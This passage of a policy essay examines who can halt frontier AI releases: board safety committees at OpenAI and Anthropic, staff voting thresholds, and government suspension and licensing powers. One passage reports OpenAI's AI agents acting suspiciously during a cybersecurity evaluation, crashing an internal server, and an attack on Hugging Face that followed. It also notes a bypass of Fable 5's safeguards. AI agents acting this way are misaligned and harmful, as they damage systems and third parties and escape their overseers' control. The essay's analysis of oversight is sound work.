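The memorandum also requires the commercial company's board to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and to disregard shareholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security issues. This rule does not apply to an employee with $2 million in shares. Directors may not treat revenue as a reason to release a model, but they could still argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

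OpenAI promised a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a release needs the committee's consent. The committee also has the authority to halt a release, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. If four members split evenly, the release would be blocked under the approval right but would go ahead under the power to halt. The memorandum does not specify a voting rule, but with four members, a simple majority, two thirds and three quarters all require three votes.

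The memorandum has enforcement provisions that a staff committee's charter lacks. The attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require his permission. He could presumably argue in court that a drastic cut to that authority broke OpenAI's promise that the committee would keep its power to halt releases.

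OpenAI might also try to renegotiate the agreement. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes should its structure hinder a share listing at a reasonable valuation.

### Two requests for delay

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

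Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and finds it encouraging, but points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers.

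The informal delays may be the better evidence. A director's question delays a release only if the company waits for the answer, so OpenAI seems to have treated the committee's review as a condition of release. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because management may have respected the committee, or the committee may never have asked it to give up much.

The evidence about what happens before a release is less reassuring. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, though OpenAI said afterwards that the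 committee would oversee the investigation.

Kolter's right to information might not have helped. He can attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and receives the same safety information as its members, but if management doesn't tell the board about a crashed server, he has no automatic right to hear about it.

The committee also appears to be understaffed. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to support its oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit staff and access to its models free of charge where the mission reasonably requires them, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The directors could use this provision to give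 Kolter a team of analysts.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

Most of the directors who would have to insist on this also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. A customer has some reason to want a better model soon and may also have reason to want a safe one.

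According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the agreements with the two states gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who don't sit on the commercial board. Kolter was the only one until September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the requirement with about a month to spare, and gives Kolter a colleague who can follow the technical arguments.

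Two directors who disagree with the rest of the board are still a small minority. The nonprofit's full board decides what authority the safety committee has, so directors who sit on both boards could in principle reduce that authority after notifying the attorneys general.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026, has put its main safeguard outside the board, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors and is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three directors. Kingston, who teaches business ethics, noted that trust appointees have formed a majority of the board since Narasimhan joined in April.

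The trust's majority may depend on the founders' cooperation. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself but can appoint or remove its fourth only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. If the trustees and founders came into conflict, the trust might be able to count on only three of the seven votes.

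Three directors cannot block a release that the board decides by simple majority. They could if approval required two thirds of the directors, because a release would then need five votes. Anthropic has not announced such a rule, but adopting one would give the trust a veto that does not depend on the disputed seat.

The trust also has only indirect influence over release decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and those directors would then need to win a board vote. This process could restrain a company that was becoming reckless over several months, but it would be of little use the week before a launch.

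The trustees may not be inclined to judge individual models. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Stokel-Walker finds that the prospectus does not plainly identify who has the final say. The two readings are compatible because a power to pause a release is different from a requirement to seek approval for one. Anthropic's scaling policy requires the board's approval only in special cases.

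Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose, even at the expense of near-term value. Investors who bought shares after this warning would have weaker grounds for complaint if the directors held back a model.

### How many votes it takes to change the trust

Anthropic already has a supermajority rule, but it serves to protect the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not to protect the public from a model. In 2023, shareholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this power as a failsafe for shareholders and explains that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune called the same power a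 "kill switch" in its report on an academic paper.

The company's charter may have been stricter. The essay *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interprets the pre-listing charter as preventing Anthropic from disempowering the trust while the trust held its special stock, though the essay says this reading seems "crazy". Both accounts could be right if shareholders could rewrite the terms of the trust but not the rights attached to its stock.

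Press coverage does not make clear what the threshold has been since the listing. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees receive a special class of share that carries votes on a few matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff may therefore have a formal say over who oversees the company, though they have none over which models it releases.

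Suppose that a change needed two thirds of all votes and that the founders' 50.1 percent counted in full. The founders would need about a third of the remaining votes, or about 70 percent of them if the threshold were 85 percent. The other shareholders could not reach a simple majority without the founders. A supermajority requirement would therefore fully protect the trust from outside investors acting without the founders, but it would protect the trust from the founders only if enough other shareholders refused to support them.

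The founders also vote as a block. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven directs all their votes, so four people can decide how 50.1 percent of the votes go. This arrangement ends only after most of the founders have gone. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share lapses. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

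### The White House accord

Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised on September 29, 2026, to involve their boards in AI safety. They signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep models from gaining unintended access to other systems.
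- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the team and the auditor, and receives reports from both.

The fourth layer could help with the directors' lack of information, because they would hear from an auditor as well as management. But nothing in the law firm's summary gives the committee a vote on releases. A company could meet all four commitments by sending the committee a report on a model that customers were already using. OpenAI's memorandum with California is much stronger, since it includes a power to halt and a court that can hear disputes.

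The accord is also voluntary. Its only mention of legislation is that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", and Trump described the approach as self-policing. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that contains many of the same principles. If it passed, a board committee of this kind could become a legal requirement, but a right to refuse a release would still have to be established separately.

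### Choosing between directors and staff

Staff have an advantage over directors when a decision is urgent or depends on technical detail. A release committee could have met between the server crash of July 4 and the restart of testing on July 7, whereas part-time directors might not yet have known about the crash. The committee might still have chosen wrongly, since employees judged that the evaluation could continue. Speed matters less for a planned release, because directors could read the file during the same ten working days as the staff.

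Directors are usually more independent than employees. Narasimhan does not need Anthropic's approval to keep his job at Novartis, while a security engineer who votes no may have to ask her manager for a pay rise the following month. But a director's independence depends on who can remove him. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's overlapping boards have some influence over that, and a director may also have investments or customers' interests to consider.

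The clearest difference is that a board has far more power to enforce its decisions than a staff committee does. Directors can dismiss managers who ignore them, while committee members can only complain to the directors, report a violation if the law protects them, or resign. The events of 2023 show that even the power to dismiss managers may not be enough.

A developer can use both kinds of committee. Suppose Larch's committee of nine works with a four-member board committee that needs three votes to approve a release. Suppose also that the directors judge models as accurately as the outsiders in the earlier example, each approving 75 percent of safe models and 35 percent of unsafe ones, and that everyone's mistakes are independent. The last column of the table assumes that one model in ten is unsafe.

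| Arrangement | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Models the directors review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, six votes | 2.5% | 91.4% | None |
| Directors alone, three votes | 12.6% | 73.8% | All |
| Staff and directors must both approve | 0.3% | 67.5% | 83% |
| Directors review only approvals by exactly six staff votes | 0.7% | 86.8% | 16% |
| Directors decide if five or six staff vote yes | 1.6% | 91.7% | 23% |

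Sending only the narrow approvals to the directors removes nearly three quarters of the staff committee's false approvals, and the directors need to study only about one model in six. Requiring a seventh staff vote would reduce false approvals slightly more, to 0.4 percent, but would double the number of safe models refused.

The last arrangement makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the staff committee alone. However, it lets directors release a model that only five of the nine staff members supported, so the staff lose their firm veto. A developer that created the committee because it distrusted commercial pressure should probably prefer the fourth arrangement, in which the directors can stop a release but cannot approve one without the committee.

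These figures are too favourable if the directors rely on the same tests as the staff. If the tests make one unsafe model in ten look safe to everybody, requiring both approvals still lets through 7.0 percent of unsafe models. Management could also bypass the directors by pressuring one more member to vote yes, turning six votes into seven. Larch's charter could prevent this by letting any two members who vote no refer the release to the board committee, whatever the vote count.

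The staff committee would in effect supply the analysts that the board committee lacks. In return, the directors could help the staff by taking over the powers that management might abuse, such as appointing its members, setting their pay and approving any dismissal. Dissenting opinions could go straight to a director like Kolter, who would then hear things that management had not told the full board.

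If the company insists that someone be able to overturn a staff refusal, the full board is a better choice than the chief executive, and its vote could also require a supermajority. On a board like Anthropic's, requiring five of seven votes to overturn a refusal would let the three directors whom the trust alone elects uphold it together.

A developer could also follow the model of OpenAI's agreement with California by promising a state attorney general that it would keep the six-vote rule. The directors could then no longer repeal the rule quietly at one meeting. The promise would also make it harder to correct a threshold that proved too strict, so the agreement should allow changes after public notice and with the attorney general's consent.

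## Approval from outside the company

An outside body can test a model, audit its developer, advise on whether to release the model, or license the release. Testing measures what the model can do, and an audit checks whether the company's safety claims are true and whether it followed its own rules. Only a licensing authority can forbid a release that the chief executive, the directors and a staff committee all want.

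Licensing can work through permits or suspensions. A developer that needs a permit must wait for the authority to approve the release, as under an approval rule. If the authority can only suspend models, the developer may release a model unless the authority stops it, as under a blocking rule. A slow or understaffed authority therefore delays releases under a permit system but lets them through under a suspension system.

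### Voluntary testing in the United States

Developers in the United States can choose whether to let the federal government test a model before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order directing agencies to design a framework for giving the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

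The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The framework could therefore exclude a model that is poor at hacking but dangerous in biology. The order sets no fee for developers and leaves agencies to work within the money Congress gives them. Outsiders cannot easily judge the framework, because the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

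The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in 2024, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as further participants. CAISI runs the models to gather evidence, but it cannot refuse a release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers the center's $15 million annual budget too small for systematic testing.

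The June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, his government took two models off the market anyway.

### The June suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12, and its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable within hours, the Miami Herald reported. The department relied on export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, called the decision a "de facto licensing regime".

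According to Sexton, the government imposed the restrictions because another company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told officials who had played no part in the earlier evaluations. When the administration lifted the restrictions, it did not explain what had changed. Sexton also complains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order. His source for the similarity compares how well the two models write code, which is weak evidence that they were equally dangerous.

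The suspension weakens the common assumption that government is always too slow. Commerce acted in less time than Larch's hypothetical committee from earlier sections would spend reading the file. But the company could not have known in advance what test it had to pass.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. If the Commission finds a serious risk of large-scale harm, it can require stronger safeguards or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers pay for their own testing and paperwork, and the Commission has to staff its investigations.

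The Commission can suspend a release, but a developer does not need its permission to launch. This power is strong because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### Evaluators inside the company

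Six employees of METR now work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

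Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. The public may therefore hear less from the biology specialists than from METR, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

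Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Publication may still embarrass a company into delaying a release, provided METR finds the problem before the launch.

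Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. METR can probably meet this condition, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that METR has also accepted computing credits from developers. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them, so they might not invite back an evaluator that was too critical.

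A staff committee could make better use of embedded evaluators than the public can. Its members could ask METR questions during the ten-day reading period and hear about doubts that were not yet firm enough to publish.

### The aducanumab vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines and can ask committees of outside experts for advice. Their votes do not bind the agency, which has set aside such a vote before.

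In November 2020, one of these committees considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed unlikely to work. Fuller data then suggested a benefit in one trial but not the other. The FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug was effective. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

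The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, under its accelerated approval rules. It based the decision on the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaques from the brain, which it judged reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that argument. Three of its members resigned within days, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

As in the Axon case, no voting threshold would have changed the outcome. A developer could likewise switch arguments after losing a vote, for example by claiming that its model adds little risk beyond that of models competitors already offer. Larch's charter would prevent this only because it requires six votes for the release itself, whatever argument management uses.

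But the FDA overrode its advisers publicly, so anyone could compare the vote with the decision and ask the agency to explain the difference. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had voted ten to nothing against a model, the public might never have learned of the vote. The FDA also had the power to refuse the drug, so patients had some protection even though the experts' vote was not binding. Companies can release frontier models without approval from any American agency.

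### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed giving the federal government a narrow power to suspend models. Politico reported on October 16, 2026, that the company had shown lawmakers a draft bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.

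The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. It would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes this wording from Politico, and CNA's version matches it.

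Other outlets described the threshold more loosely. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* omits "seriously", and without that word Commerce could count minor injuries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* also omits "imminent", and its headline mentions 50 deaths but no injuries. It describes Commerce as the only agency that could stop a model, but Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that the department could not do so without the judge.

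Developers of models below the threshold would still have to test them, publish the findings and report serious incidents, so Mother Jones goes too far when it claims that the government could not regulate these models. The magazine is right that the power to block would not cover harms such as AI-powered fraud.

The "imminent" condition may be harder to meet than the numerical ones. If Larch could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, an attacker might still need many months in a laboratory. An evaluator could be certain that the model was dangerous but unable to show that anyone was about to use it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino describes the bill's aim more broadly, as letting Commerce ask a court to block a model that has dangerous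 capabilities and insufficient safeguards. A bill with that wording would cover many more models.

The 72-hour deadline also offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose the company releases Larch on day 1, between two periodic assessments. The evaluator starts work on day 10, finishes on day 40 and reports on day 43. Customers have used the model for six weeks by the time Commerce learns of the danger, and the department still has to persuade a judge.

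If Commerce acts only with an evaluator's support, as Cimino's description suggests, three parties must agree before a model is suspended. Suppose each party, like a member of the invented committee, objects to 70 percent of unsafe models and 20 percent of safe ones. If their judgements are independent, all three object to 34.3 percent of unsafe models and 0.8 percent of safe ones, so 65.7 percent of unsafe models stay on the market. If a release instead needed approval from all three, as with the unanimous emergency panel described earlier, 2.7 percent of unsafe models would be released.

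In practice, the judge and the department would probably rely on the evaluator's report, so they would agree more often than this. The process would then stop more models, both unsafe and safe. Even so, the process is designed to make suspension difficult, whereas a supermajority rule on a staff committee makes release difficult.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was much harsher and argued that Anthropic seemed more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone. Bullock offered a more charitable explanation, that a hostile president could easily abuse a power to shut down models. Anthropic had good reason to worry about this after June.

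### Stronger proposals and a private standards body

Four current proposals differ in who could stop a model and when.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Permit needed before release? | Could an order reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge, at Commerce's request | No | Unclear; press reports mention release and use |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | No | Yes |
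| Amodei's November principles | A public authority, under a set procedure | Not specified | Yes |
| Sexton's vetting plan | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Yes | Oversight continues during training, but the ban is on release |

The FRONTIER Act has a 72-hour reporting rule like the one in Anthropic's draft, but it would let the secretary issue an emergency order without going to court. Sexton's main criticism is that nobody would have to decide whether a model is safe enough before the public gets it. He would require that decision for every frontier model, give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and put a time limit on any order to block a release.

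Amodei has moved towards supporting broader government powers over the past year. In June, he wrote that government should block or reverse releases that do not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He compared this to inspecting aircraft before they enter service. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists automated AI research among the four risk areas he wanted outside testers to cover. The October draft allows suspension for only three dangers, which do not include automated research.

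The principles that Amodei published on November 30 would bring this area back. After a large gain in capability, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and the authority could extend the wait. The other four principles, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), are:

- Developers would have to assess risks before training and internal use as well as before public release, and disclose serious incidents.
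- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models, and authorities could halt training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of an employee.
- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

Anthropic's position on state law has also shifted. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for any federal override of state rules to be "surgical". The company's October draft would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but Cimino promised to revise that part after the criticism. In November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed the AI rules.

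Some critics think even these powers would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause or ban is neither feasible nor desirable.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would bar developers from deploying the most powerful models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Mandatory testing amounts to a licence only if the law also sets a passing standard or lets officials refuse a release. Otherwise, a developer could comply fully and still release a model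 that did badly.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would have no government oversight and could launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It might agree on technical standards faster than Congress could, and a staff committee could use those standards to judge a safety case. But it would not be a licensing body. Without legal backing, its authority would depend on what the companies signed, and they could presumably leave.

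### Objections to outside control

Developers already have a lot of influence over the rules that would bind them. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Hatheway objects to companies helping to design the federal review of their own models. But industry influence does not necessarily weaken rules. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, which The Decoder suggests would favour large, rich companies and might keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Lawmakers therefore have to consider who can afford to comply with a rule as well as how strict it is.

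Evaluators paid by developers may go easy on them to keep the contract, even under Anthropic's draft, which bans payments tied to the result. Congress could reduce this pressure by having developers pay into a common fund and letting Commerce assign the evaluators, so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. She proposes a network of independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, the amount in a draft House bill that IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes. More money would help, but good tests also take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP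 Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for describing its override of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would need.

Those shortages would also slow decisions. Sexton acknowledges that the FDA can take years, while developers release new models every few months. A deadline would help, but the law must also specify what happens when the authority misses it. If the developer can then release the model, the permit system becomes a suspension system whenever reviewers fall behind.

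Political misuse is the objection with the most direct evidence. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the June suspension, and the company sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned, as Tom's Hardware reported, that the government could use its early access against companies in conflict with the administration. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible response, though it takes time in an emergency. Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for a few days on its own and require a court order to extend the suspension. A short suspension could still ruin a launch, but officials would have to defend their evidence soon afterwards.

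### What a staff committee can do that outsiders cannot

A staff committee can block a training run before it begins because the plan for protecting the weights is poor, without having to show that 50 people are in danger. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay was a similar decision, and the company plans to wait longer if its security and alignment work is still inadequate in January. If Anthropic had a committee like Larch's, four members could insist on that delay even if the chief executive changed his mind.

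Outside authorities could also halt training under the FRONTIER Act or Amodei's principles, but they would have to learn of the problem and then justify an order. Company staff are already there when a test goes wrong. They can also discuss the model's architecture, which METR generally cannot see, and ask for changes too small for a regulator to order.

A committee can also act on weaker evidence. The test results that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra were a good reason for caution, but Commerce would have struggled to present them to a judge as evidence of an imminent risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. Four committee members could have blocked the model because they were not convinced it was safe.

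The committee's main disadvantage is that it controls releases at only one company. If it blocks Larch, a rival can release a similar model the next week and take the customers. A legal waiting period would delay the rival too, which would make it much easier for staff to support caution at their own company.

Congress could connect internal committees to outside evaluation by requiring developers to tell their outside evaluator within 72 hours if a committee refuses a model or an executive overrides its vote. Commerce would then receive a warning from people who had read the whole file, possibly before anyone outside the company had used the model. But a vote against release could bring federal investigators to the company, so management would have even more reason to pressure members before they voted.
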